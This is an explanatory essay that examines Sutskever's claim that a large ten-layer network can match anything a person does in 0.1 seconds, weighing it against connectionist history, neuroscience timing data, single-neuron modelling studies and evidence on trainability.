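# Sutskever's argument that a ten-layer network can do what a person does in a fraction of a second

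## The argument and where it came from

The deep learning hypothesis is the claim that a big neural network with ten layers can do anything a human can do in 0.1 seconds. Ilya Sutskever, who gave it that name, was a researcher at Google when he presented the argument in Montreal in December 2014. He was speaking at NIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The conference programme, *Oral Session 4*, lists a twenty-minute slot on 9 December for *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, a paper by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le about a network that translated English sentences into French.

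The hypothesis was Sutskever's reason for expecting such networks to succeed, not a finding of that paper. He reasoned that neurons are slow, yet people do many hard things quickly, so the work behind those things cannot take many steps in a row. He returned to the argument in December 2024, when the paper won the conference's Test of Time award. People who repeat it now often say "a second" instead of 0.1 seconds, which multiplies the number of steps by ten.

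### What a ten-layer network is

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. The weights are adjustable connection strengths that determine what the neuron computes. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both have a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation "and". If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it computes "or".

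A layer is a set of artificial neurons that compute at the same time, each taking its inputs from earlier layers. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer processes the pixel values, the next layer processes the first layer's output, and so on until the last layer produces a label. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The depth of the network is the number of layers a signal crosses in turn. It is also the number of serial steps in a forward pass, meaning operations that must each wait for the result of the one before.

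A layer takes one step whether it has ten neurons or a million. This is why the hypothesis includes both "big" and "ten-layer". The network can do an enormous amount of work, as long as it does nearly all of it in parallel.

### From slow neurons to ten layers

Sutskever's slide on the hypothesis also turns up in an introductory course at the University of Toronto, where Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, credited the slides to him. The reasoning runs as follows, with one premise (the fourth) that the slide leaves unstated:

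1. A neuron fires at most 100 times a second.
2. People can solve simple perceptual tasks in 0.1 seconds.
3. So at most ten firings can follow one another while a person solves such a task.
4. An artificial neuron is roughly as capable as a real one.
5. So a big ten-layer network can do the task too.

A neuron can fire at most 100 times per second, so it can fire at most 10 times in 0.1 seconds. If the task took a full second, the limit would be 100 firings, and the same reasoning would imply only that a hundred-layer network can do it.

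Billions of neurons can be active at each of the ten steps, which is why the network is large. A real neuron may also fire several times within the 0.1 seconds, and brains contain loops, while signals in a plain layered network only go forward. Neither fact on its own invalidates the inference, because one can copy the whole set of neurons once for each step and have each copy take its inputs from the previous one. Ten steps of a looping network then become ten layers of a network without loops.

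In Guerzhoy's copy of the slide, the argument starts from "simple perceptual tasks" but its conclusion covers anything a human can do in a fraction of a second. This is a smaller step than it seems, because the reasoning depends only on the time limit, not on the task being perceptual. Still, perception is the most obvious example of people being this fast, and most of what one would call thinking takes longer.

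### The guest post of January 2015

Sutskever published the fullest written version of the argument a month after the talk, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post on the blog of the Caltech computer scientist Yisong Yue. He gave four arguments for the power of large deep networks, ending with the one about slow neurons. The other three concern what layered networks can compute in general. For instance, he pointed out that a deep enough circuit can carry out any algorithm, with one layer for each time step, so deeper circuits can carry out longer algorithms. Only the argument from neurons gives a depth for a particular task, which is the number of seconds a person takes to do it multiplied by 100.

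Sutskever wrote that if "even just one person in the entire world" has learned to do some highly complex task in a fraction of a second, that is very convincing evidence that a large deep network could do it as well. This follows from his premises, because the hypothesis is about what a network of neurons can do in a few steps, and one person who can do the task shows that it is possible, however many others fail. Suppose one radiologist in the world can spot a certain tumour at a glance. She may have needed twenty years to learn this, but those years changed the connections in her brain, and her neurons still have time for only a few firings in a row during the glance.

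The post also addresses the worry that the network might have to be impossibly large. Size was the problem with an older argument for neural networks. A network with a single layer between input and output can reproduce any function if it has one neuron for every possible input, since it can then memorise the answers. For black-and-white images of 37 pixels, that takes about 137 billion neurons, more than the roughly 86 billion in a human brain, and every further pixel doubles the number. Sutskever replied that the brain is not exponentially large, so a network that matches it at a fast task need not be either. Copying each of the brain's neurons ten times, once per step, would give some 860 billion artificial neurons, a number that does not double with every pixel. He called this bound "super-pessimistic" and expected the real requirement to be much smaller, in part because real neurons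 may be noisy. If so, the brain may use many of them for an operation that one artificial neuron performs alone.

Sutskever called the argument a plausible hypothesis, "not scientific fact", because real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, though they might also be much less powerful. He was less precise about time than the slide was. He gave recognising an object, a face or an emotion and understanding speech as examples of what people do in 0.1 seconds, but by the end of the same sentence he had changed this to "a fraction of a second". That phrase also covers 0.4 seconds, which at 100 firings per second allows forty steps rather than ten.

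### A network that exists and a network one can find

Sutskever qualified his remark about the lone expert by saying that the network would solve the task "if only its connections are set to the appropriate values". The speed of neurons supports the claim that such values exist, but it does not show how to set the connections or that a learning procedure will find those values with the available data and computing power.

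Sutskever opens the guest post with two separate requirements for any model, that it be powerful and that it be trainable. The slides in Guerzhoy's course show what happens when one is missing. A Python program can compute practically anything, but no learning algorithm at the time could produce the code from a large set of inputs and outputs. Logistic regression, a statistical method equivalent to a single artificial neuron, is easy to fit to data but too weak for hard problems.

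Sutskever made the same distinction in an early 2015 interview on the podcast Talking Machines, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. He found the optimisation "a little bit" magical, because the search for good weights succeeds in practice even though no theorem guarantees that it will. It did not seem magical to him that a large, deep network can compute complicated things with the right weights.

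The distinction also reconciles the hypothesis with an admission in the guest post. Sutskever conceded there that one cannot predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem, though one often can if a network of manageable size has already solved a similar one. This would be puzzling if the hypothesis were a forecast about trained networks, at least for tasks that people do at a glance. As a claim about which networks could exist, the hypothesis is compatible with failures to train them.

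### Earlier talks and Dean's slide

Sutskever had been making the argument since at least 2013, well before Montreal. In Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, the data scientist Ben Lorica described two talks from a single week, one by Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, and one by Sutskever at a 2013 machine learning meetup in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Lorica, both speakers were confident that large ten-layer networks could equal humans at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds, given enough training data. This claim is more careful than the later slide because it covers only perception and includes a condition about training.

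Lorica also recorded that the number ten came only partly from neuroscience. Networks of eight to ten layers worked well in practice, and both speakers alluded to recipes for training them, but little theory explained why that depth should be the right one. The firing rate of neurons supplied a loose rationale. Engineers had already reached the same number by trial and error, so there is reason to be a little suspicious of the arithmetic as an independent derivation. In the 2015 guest post, Sutskever used "large deep networks" to mean networks of 10 to 20 layers, because those were the ones that the algorithms of the day could train, and his example for object recognition was a network of 50 layers. This does not contradict the hypothesis, since surplus layers can pass a signal along unchanged, but it does suggest that nobody was treating ten as an exact figure.

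Dean had a slide with nearly the same sentence. On 8 December 2014, the day before Sutskever's talk, coderush (2014) posted *Large Scale Deep Learning*, a link to a deck of Dean's slides, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter quoted a line from page 26, which said that whatever humans can do in 0.1 seconds, "the right big 10-layer network can do too". Another matched the deck to a video of a keynote by Dean. O'Donovan (2014), in *Jeff Dean*, a message sent to a university mailing list on 15 October, places that keynote at a conference on recommender systems the week before. So Dean was probably showing the line two months before Sutskever's talk in Montreal, though the dates don't show which of the two colleagues came up with it. Dean's wording is slightly better than Sutskever's, because "the right" makes clear that most networks of that size will not do.

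One reader on Hacker News doubted that people recognise images and voices in 0.1 seconds, and cited a guess from a radio programme that even the simplest thought takes 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, which at Sutskever's rate would mean 25 to 50 steps. Another proposed measuring progress in AI by whether it can match what people do in longer and longer intervals, but suspected that what people do in three or four seconds differs in kind from what they do in less than one. A third objected that the idea was not new.

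### The hundred-step constraint

That reader pointed to the connectionists of the 1980s, researchers who modelled the mind as a network of simple units working in parallel. The passage quoted in coderush's thread comes from *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. They put the speed of a neuron at a few milliseconds and observed that people carry out complex behaviours in a few hundred milliseconds, so an entire behaviour must fit into fewer than a hundred time steps. The AI programs of the day required millions. This limit is the hundred-step constraint, which later writers usually state for a mental act lasting about a second. Feldman and Ballard assumed somewhat faster neurons than Sutskever did. At five milliseconds a step, 0.1 seconds would hold twenty steps instead of ten.

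David Rumelhart and James McClelland took up the constraint in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the two-volume work that made connectionism widely known. They used it to argue against the view that thinking is a symbolic program that applies one rule after another. If someone recognises a word in half a second, and a proposed program for doing so needs a million operations in sequence, then the brain cannot be running that program with one neural firing per operation. They concluded that psychologists should look for explanations that need no more than about a hundred sequential operations, and that complex tasks would therefore require many operations to run in parallel.

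Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the symbolic picture in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), answered that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. One can infer the speed of a mental program from the firing rate of neurons only with a theory of how neurons carry out the program's basic operations. They added that firing may not always be the event that matters, for instance in memory and learning. They regarded absolute speed as a fact about the hardware and concluded that the constraint ruled nothing out. A symbolic program can also run on parallel hardware.

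Connectionists reply that a program can't be separated so cleanly from the hardware it runs on. As Rumelhart and McClelland had already argued, a given kind of hardware suits some algorithms and makes others impractically slow, so the fact that the brain has very many slow parts is evidence about which algorithms it runs. Anyone who claims that the brain performs a million serial operations in half a second also needs to explain which events in the brain are fast enough to be those operations. This reply seems right, though it doesn't refute symbolic theories as a class. The speed constraint is a problem for any theory that needs a long chain of serial steps but doesn't specify what carries them out.

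Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about steps also applies to artificial networks, since one kind of unit can compute in two steps what takes another kind a great many. Sutskever gave a good example, though for a different purpose. A network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and a modest number of neurons can sort N numbers of N bits each. This surprised him so much that he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers, and he found it easy. A circuit of simple logic gates with the same two layers would have to be gigantic, because a neuron compares a whole weighted sum with a threshold in one step and no tiny circuit of gates can do that.

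Feldman and the connectionists used the slowness of neurons to reject theories of the mind that require a million serial steps. Their argument assumes that neurons are slow and that each firing is one step. Sutskever used the same slowness to argue that a ten-layer network can do what a person does in a fraction of a second. His argument also assumes that an artificial neuron does about as much in one step as a real neuron does. If a real neuron carries out a long computation between firings, then ten firings contain many more than ten steps, and ten layers of artificial neurons may be too few.

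## Are neurons slow enough and simple enough for the argument to work?

A neuron that fires at most 100 times a second needs about 10 milliseconds between spikes, the electrical pulses it sends when it fires. But the hypothesis depends on the delay between a neuron's spike and the spike it sets off in the next neuron, which the maximum firing rate doesn't determine. If that delay were 2 milliseconds, fifty neurons could fire one after another within 0.1 seconds without any of them firing twice, but if it were 20 milliseconds, only five could.

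Some neural pathways take only a couple of milliseconds per stage. *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing* (Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen, 2001) describes neurons in the auditory cortex of bats that respond 8 milliseconds after a sound begins, and the signal passes through several stages in that time. At that pace, about fifty steps would fit into 0.1 seconds. So dividing 0.1 seconds by the interval between a neuron's spikes is not a valid way to count steps in general. It could still give the right number for vision, where researchers have measured the delays.

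### How fast signals cross the visual system

Thorpe and Imbert made a related calculation in 1989, which Thorpe and colleagues restate. Some neurons in the primate brain respond selectively to faces, food or familiar objects 100 to 150 milliseconds after a picture appears. A signal from the eye's light receptors crosses about ten layers of neurons to reach them, which leaves little more than 10 milliseconds per layer. Neurons in the cortex rarely fire much faster than 100 times a second, so each has time for at most one spike before the next layer has to respond. Thorpe and Imbert took the number ten from the anatomy of the visual system, while Sutskever got it from the firing rate. The two numbers agree only because a visual signal happens to take about as long to get from one neuron to the next as a fast neuron takes between two spikes.

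In *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, Thorpe and Gautrais chart when each visual area responds to a picture. The first responses on their chart come 30 to 50 milliseconds after the picture appears. Each later area follows about 10 milliseconds after the one before, and face-selective neurons in the temporal lobe respond at 80 to 100 milliseconds. Part of each delay is travel time, because fibres within the cortex conduct signals at less than a metre per second. That leaves as little as 5 to 10 milliseconds for computing at each cortical stage. A signal probably crosses at least two neurons in each area, so a single step may well take closer to 5 milliseconds than 10.

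A person's reaction time includes much more than the time it takes to see. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) got around this by also recording brain activity. They showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. The participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. But about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, signals over the front of the brain had already begun to differ between trials with and without an animal.

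Most of the other 300 milliseconds presumably went into choosing and carrying out the response. At 10 milliseconds a step, there is time for 44 steps before the response and 15 before the brain signal. The second figure is the better estimate of how much computing the visual part of the task takes, but it is still an overestimate because the 150 milliseconds include the delay in the eye. The Hacker News reader's figure of 0.25 to 0.5 seconds for the simplest thought fits reaction times.

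This experiment supports a figure of 0.15 seconds, so 0.1 was slightly optimistic. But 0.1 is still close, because in a later experiment people began to move their eyes towards an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds, including the time taken to respond. Practice does not seem to shorten the processing further. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. We would expect this if every picture has to pass through the same series of stages.

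### Loops and the number of steps

The direct route from the eye to the temporal lobe has roughly ten stages. The visual system also contains loops, in which neurons excite others in the same area or send signals back to an earlier area. If a signal goes from area A to area B, back to A and then to B again, it takes four processing steps through two areas. A network without loops can reproduce this with four layers that copy A, B, A and B in that order, with the same weights in both copies of an area.

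Loops add depth, but they also take time. At 5 to 10 milliseconds a step, the extra trip back to A and forward to B takes 10 to 20 milliseconds. A signal can take at most 10 to 20 steps in 0.1 seconds, however the neurons are wired.

It is less clear how much the brain uses loops in the first 0.1 seconds. Thorpe and colleagues argue that the fastest recognition is largely feed-forward, meaning that signals go from earlier areas to later ones without returning. Part of their evidence is that neurons late in the pathway are already selective at the start of their response. But simulations of spiking neurons have shown that loops can act fast enough to contribute in that time. Dividing the time by the delay is safer because it doesn't depend on the wiring. With delays of 5 to 10 milliseconds, 0.1 seconds allows 10 to 20 steps, and the 0.15 seconds of the animal task allow 15 to 30. Fifty steps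 would require vision to work as fast as a bat's hearing, and there is no evidence that it does.

Ten is therefore at the low end of a fairly narrow range. The speed premise holds up well overall, since even fifty steps would be far fewer than the millions that the hundred-step constraint was meant to rule out. With a full second instead of 0.1 seconds, the same delays would allow 100 to 200 steps.

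### What it takes to copy one neuron

The argument also works only if a real neuron does little more per spike than an artificial one does with its weighted sum. But a neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs spread over long branches called dendrites, where the inputs can affect one another before any signal reaches the cell body.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a type of neuron with large branching dendrites, from a rat's cortex. They stimulated the simulated cell with random input spikes and trained the networks to predict from the same inputs in which milliseconds the cell would fire. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, they kept adding layers until the network was 99% accurate,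 which took five to eight layers and, in most cases, about 1,000 artificial neurons. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

Two comparisons in the preprint help to explain the result. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) first used a network with one hidden artificial neuron to copy a textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. The copy was almost perfect. If real neurons worked like the textbook model, Sutskever's premise that artificial and biological neurons are about equally capable would be almost exactly right.

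The simulated pyramidal cell was also tested without its NMDA receptors, which are molecules at the synapses, the junctions where a neuron receives its inputs. These receptors pass much more current if the surrounding membrane is already excited, so the effect of one input depends on whether nearby inputs are active, and that effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without the receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 artificial neurons copied the cell about as well as seven layers had copied the complete version. Most of the extra depth was therefore needed to reproduce the interactions between inputs in the dendrites.

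### Human neurons are harder to copy

The work described so far concerned a rat. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared simulations of 12 human neurons and 12 rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of a paper that PNAS published in July 2026. They trained networks of one fixed size, with three layers of 128 artificial neurons each, on every cell and measured how well the networks copied it, rather than adding layers until the copy was good enough.

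Their measure, the Functional Complexity Index (FCI), starts from a score called the AUC. Take one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in the first than in the second. The index is then

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator is 2. An excellent copy, with an AUC of 0.999, gives the cell an FCI of 0, and a poor copy, with an AUC of 0.9, gives it an FCI of 1. A higher FCI means the cell is harder to imitate.

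The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), the data page for the published paper, lists non-overlapping ranges of 0.31 to 0.43 for the human cells and 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells. The averages correspond to the network putting about 6 in 1,000 pairs of milliseconds in the wrong order for a human cell and about 3 in 1,000 for a rat cell. Because the scale is logarithmic, they do not mean that a human neuron computes 70% more. Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to human neurons' larger dendrites, different branching, and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. When they gave all the cells rat synapses, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

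The index holds the number of layers fixed, so it doesn't show how many layers a network would need to copy a human neuron, but it does suggest that the number is higher than for a rat neuron. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that deeper networks copied neurons of both species better, but that the human neuron was harder to copy at every depth they tried.

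A copy with an AUC of 0.99 may be less faithful than the score suggests. The cells in this comparison fired about once per second, so about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contained no spike, and a network can score well largely by recognising those. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) gives an example from a simulated cell of the hippocampus, in which small electrical spikes within the dendrites strongly influenced when the cell fired. A score of the same type could not distinguish predictions that took these dendritic spikes into account from predictions that ignored them.

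### From ten steps to fifty layers or more

If one neuron does the work of five to eight layers, then ten neurons in sequence do the work of 50 to 80 layers. With twenty steps in 0.1 seconds, which also fits the timing data, the range becomes 100 to 160. At 1,000 artificial neurons for each real one, the earlier bound on the network's size rises from 860 billion artificial neurons to 860 trillion, though it still doesn't grow exponentially.

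Timothy Lillicrap, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind, did the same arithmetic in the other direction. He suggested to Quanta Magazine that if a real neuron is like a five-layer network, a 50-layer image-recognition network might be equivalent to ten real neurons in a row. Engineers had by then built image networks of that depth for practical reasons, and ten is about the number of stages that Thorpe and Imbert counted in the visual system. But the match depends on the numbers chosen, since eight layers per neuron or a network of another depth would have given a different answer.

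The figure of 50 to 80 is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low. Both the rat study and the human study copied simulated neurons. Real neurons may do things that the simulations leave out, because nobody can yet record everything that goes into and comes out of a real neuron, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine. For example, Aizenbud and colleagues left out the sodium and calcium channels that make dendrites more active, because few well-tested models of them exist.

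The estimate may also be too high for other reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound, since a much smaller network that copies the neuron equally well might exist without their training procedure finding it. Michael London, a coauthor, also warned that the number of layers has no simple relation to complexity. A single layer might be enough if it were exponentially wider, but the network would then no longer have the modest size that makes the hypothesis interesting.

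*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) supports the suspicion that the original copies used more adjustable numbers than they needed. It presents an artificial unit, modelled more closely on a cortical neuron, that matched the firing of a simulated pyramidal cell with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions. This unit is more elaborate than the artificial neurons in Sutskever's argument, so the result doesn't show that fewer layers of those neurons would be enough.

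A network also doesn't need to reproduce every spike of every neuron to the millisecond to recognise a face. How much depth this saves depends on which details of a neuron's behaviour matter for the task, and nobody knows that in general. Kim and colleagues found that two layers explained 96% of the variation in their cell's voltage below the firing threshold but missed much of the effect of the dendritic spikes. Whether the network needs more than two layers per neuron would depend on whether the task relies on what those two layers miss.

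### Noisy neurons and powerful neurons

Sutskever replied in 2015 to the worry that real neurons are more powerful than artificial ones by saying that they may also be noisy. Thorpe and colleagues give figures for how large this effect could be. Suppose neurons transmit a quantity through their firing rate and the next stage has 10 milliseconds to read it. The brain would need 281 redundant neurons to convey a rate of 100 spikes per second to within 10 either way, with 90% confidence. One artificial neuron can transmit the same quantity exactly.

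Thorpe and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain uses a better code. Ten neurons with one spike each can send more than 3.6 million different messages if the order in which they fire carries information, compared with eleven if only the number of spikes counts. So the penalty for noise may be much smaller than a factor of 281.

Noise mostly affects how many neurons the brain needs side by side. Pooling the signals of 281 neurons takes one step, so an artificial network that doesn't need the pooling can be narrower but no shallower. Noise would reduce the 50 to 80 layers only if it drowned out the interactions in the dendrites that made the extra layers necessary. This may happen to the small sodium spikes, which Kim and colleagues describe as sensitive to slight changes in the input and unreliable in how they spread. But they describe the slower events driven by NMDA receptors,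 which accounted for most of the depth in the rat study, as more robust. Sutskever's reply therefore supports the claim that the network can be a manageable size better than it supports the claim that ten layers are enough.

A decade later, in November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* how training would have to change for models to learn as people do. Sutskever answered that people prove that such learning is possible, but that one obstacle might be that "human neurons do more compute than we think". He added that if this plays an important role, things might be more difficult. He was talking about learning and did not mention the ten layers, but the ten-layer argument requires that human neurons not do much more than artificial ones.

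A critic who commented on the interview the same day called the original argument "extraordinarily dubious" because it treats an artificial neuron as the computational equivalent of a biological one. Evidence from single cells supports the objection to that premise, but the argument does not need equivalence. It needs only some network of fixed, fairly small depth that can stand in for each neuron. These stand-ins can be chained together, so the total depth is the number of steps multiplied by the depth of one stand-in. On present evidence, that total is more likely to be in the tens or low hundreds than exactly ten. The argument therefore still supports the claim that a network of modest, finite depth can do what a person does in 0.1 seconds, but the figure of ten layers is right only for neurons much simpler than those in the cortex.

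## From a network that could exist to one that can be trained

The argument from slow neurons supports only the claim that some setting of a network's weights would perform the task. It doesn't establish that a learning procedure will find such weights. Nobody can read the connections out of a brain and copy them into a network, so engineers have to find the weights some other way.

Sutskever and his coauthors also claimed that such a network could be trained. In the introduction to *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), the translation paper behind the Montreal talk, they considered a large network for which good weights exist, "for example, because humans can solve the task very rapidly". If the labelled examples contain enough information to determine the weights, they wrote, "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". In the guest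 post of January 2015, Sutskever explained why he thought backpropagation would find them.

### How training finds the weights

Gradient descent starts from random weights. The computer runs training examples, such as labelled photographs, through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Backpropagation, a calculation that works backwards from the last layer, determines for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The computer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples. Sutskever recommended stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only a small batch of examples, typically 128.

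Because the procedure considers only small changes to the weights, it may stop where no small change helps, even if much better weights exist. Finding the best weights is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Sutskever pointed out that this is true for some datasets even if the network has only three hidden neurons. "And yet, SGD just solves it in practice", he wrote, referring to stochastic gradient descent.

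NP-hardness doesn't contradict the training claim, because it concerns finding the best possible weights in the worst case, while an engineer only needs good weights for the data at hand. But it does mean that the existence of good weights isn't enough to make the claim true. The data must also have some property that makes good weights easier to find.

Whether a network can be trained also depends on details of the training procedure. According to Sutskever, researchers believed for many years that gradient descent could not train deep networks from random starting weights, because it failed whenever they tried. The starting weights they used were too small. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights, so if each one halves it, ten layers shrink it to about a thousandth. Larger starting weights fixed the problem. Weights that would have made those networks work presumably existed all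 along, but training had not found them.

### Easy correlations and the parity problem

Sutskever argues that training works because a network first picks up the most blatant correlations between input and output, then devotes some hidden neurons to them, which lets it detect subtler correlations. Photographs contain many blatant correlations. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed that pet photographs with a large green lawn almost always showed a dog, so a network could begin to tell dogs from cats by detecting green.

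Sutskever tested this idea on parity, a problem without easy correlations. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Even someone who knows 30 of 31 bits can do no better than chance, because the parity still depends on the last bit. Sutskever trained networks to compute the parity of 25 bits and of 29 bits, but never succeeded with 31.

A small ten-layer network can compute the parity of 31 bits. To find the parity of two bits, one neuron computes "or", another computes "and", and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second result from the first. Repeating this on pairs of bits, and passing along any unpaired bit, reduces 31 bits to 16, then to 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes five rounds of two layers each and 92 neurons in total. The existence claim is therefore true for 31 bits, but Sutskever's training runs still failed.

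He added that he was not calling the task impossible to learn, and that larger starting weights might have helped. Parity is also not a counterexample to the deep learning hypothesis, since people cannot tell at a glance whether 31 digits contain an odd number of ones. The tasks people can do at a glance are probably easier to train a network to do, because evolution and experience had to produce the brain's connections too. Human ability therefore gives the training claim only weak support, as the brain may learn in a way quite unlike gradient descent.

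### How much data N weights need

A network can also fit its training examples and then fail on new ones. Sutskever used a counting argument from Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) to estimate how many examples prevent this. If training selects one function from a finite set of H, performance on the training examples will be close to performance on new ones once the number of examples exceeds log H by a small constant factor. A computer usually stores each weight in 32 bits, so a network with N weights has at most 2^(32N) possible settings, and log H (to base 2) is at most 32N. If only 4 bits of each weight matter and the rest is noise, this limit falls to 4N.

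The logarithm appears because each example rules out a fixed share of the bad settings. Suppose a setting would get more than 10% of new cases wrong. The chance that it gets m random training examples right is less than 0.9^m, so the expected number of bad settings that pass all m is less than 2^(32N) × 0.9^m. This drops below 1 when m exceeds about 210N. The "small constant factor" is about 7 (210N/32N) for an error of 10%, and it grows as the allowed error shrinks.

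Sutskever's translation network had 384 million weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, the counting argument requires more than 1.5 billion examples. He and his coauthors trained the network on 12 million sentence pairs containing 348 million French words. If each French word counts as an example, the network still had fewer examples than weights, yet it translated new sentences well. Its training data also fell slightly short of a looser rule from the 2013 talks, which Lorica reported in Gradient Flow as roughly one training case per weight. The amount of data the counting argument gives is enough, but a network can succeed with less.

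With 86 billion neurons and, say, 1,000 connections each, the network in the neuron argument would have 86 trillion weights, even if all ten layers shared them. At four examples per weight, training it would take 344 trillion labelled examples. A person who saw ten examples a second would need more than a million years to see them all. The training claim is plausible only if a much smaller network can do the same task, as Sutskever expected, or if training needs far fewer examples than this estimate.

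### "Success is guaranteed"

The slides that Guerzhoy credited to Sutskever end with the heading "Success is guaranteed" and three conditions. The network, the set of labelled examples and the budget for GPUs, the chips that do the computing, must all be big enough. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) reused the slides two years later and made a version of that heading their title, *Success is the only possible outcome*. *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), an interview with Sutskever, had the subtitle "How to almost necessarily succeed". Sutskever was more careful in the guest post, where he wrote that a large, deep network "probably will" solve the problem, or at least come close.

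The guarantee means little unless someone specifies how large is "large enough", because any failure can be blamed on a network, dataset or budget that was too small. For 31-bit parity, a dataset of all 2.1 billion possible strings would surely be large enough, because no new cases would be left to get wrong. Sutskever admits that nobody can predict whether the method will work on a given problem, which amounts to conceding that he could not specify these sizes in advance.

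The training claim depends on labelled data, whereas people, according to the same slides, seem to learn from very little of it. Parents do point at things and name them, but children learn most words some other way. So people's quick recognition supports the existence claim, but they did not learn it by the method in the training claim. Learning without labels was "still very hard" for networks in 2016, and in the guest post Sutskever had called it "completely mysterious".

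### Bengio's comment on kernel machines

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher in Montreal, objected in the comments under the guest post that Sutskever's reasons why deep networks succeed would apparently apply just as well to kernel machines. A kernel machine compares a new input with stored training examples and bases its answer mainly on the similar ones. Given enough examples and an efficient training method, it too can fit almost any function.

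According to Bengio, the advantage of deep networks is that they can handle cases unlike those in the training data. His example was photographs of people, who differ in gender, hair colour, age and whether they wear glasses. A deep network can learn to detect each factor separately, without having seen every combination. Twenty yes-or-no factors produce over a million combinations, and a kernel machine that relies on overall similarity may need examples of many of them.

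Sutskever replied that a kernel machine of reasonable size is no more powerful than a network with a single hidden layer, since neither can carry out a many-step computation. That answers Bengio on slow neurons, because ten firings in a row correspond to ten layers, not to a vote among stored examples. It does not explain why trained networks do well on natural problems. Bengio said he was not entirely sure why the assumption of separate factors works so well. Sutskever called the fit between deep networks and such problems "a very nontrivial fact about the universe" and described his own two explanations as idle speculation. So in 2015 the training claim rested mostly on the record of networks that had worked.

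### Image recognition from 2012 to 2015

Much of that record came from ImageNet, a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Layers in the winning network | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 8 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 22 | 6.7% |
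| 2015 | 152 | 3.6% |

Sutskever and two colleagues built the 2012 network. The human error rate usually used for comparison, 5.1%, comes from one person who had practised on the categories. That person could look at each photograph for as long as necessary and consult examples of each category, so the figure is weak evidence of what people can recognise in 0.1 seconds. The comparison does show that training could find weights good enough to rival a careful human.

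The best networks already had more than ten layers when Sutskever gave his talk. He wrote a month later that the best object recognition networks had 20 to 25 successive layers. A ten-layer network might still be able to do as well, because deeper networks may simply be easier to train to the same standard. Beyond a certain point, extra layers added little. Among the networks that Elsayed and colleagues list, one with 50 layers identified 75.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, and one with 152 layers 77.8%.

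### Translation takes longer than a glance

The network in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* used one set of four layers to read an English sentence and condense it into 8,000 numbers, and a second set of four to turn those numbers into French. It processed one word at a time, reusing the same layers for each word. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. A single network scored 30.6, a conventional statistical system 33.3, and the best system of the time 37.0.

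Nobody translates a sentence of 20 to 30 words in 0.1 seconds. If a person needs ten seconds, neurons that fire 100 times a second have time for 1,000 steps. The network also took far more than ten steps, because each French word depended on the one before it. Writing 25 words through four layers takes 100 sequential steps, and reading the English sentence adds more. The result was good evidence that gradient descent can train such networks on a hard task, but it did not test whether ten layers can do what people do in a fraction of a second.

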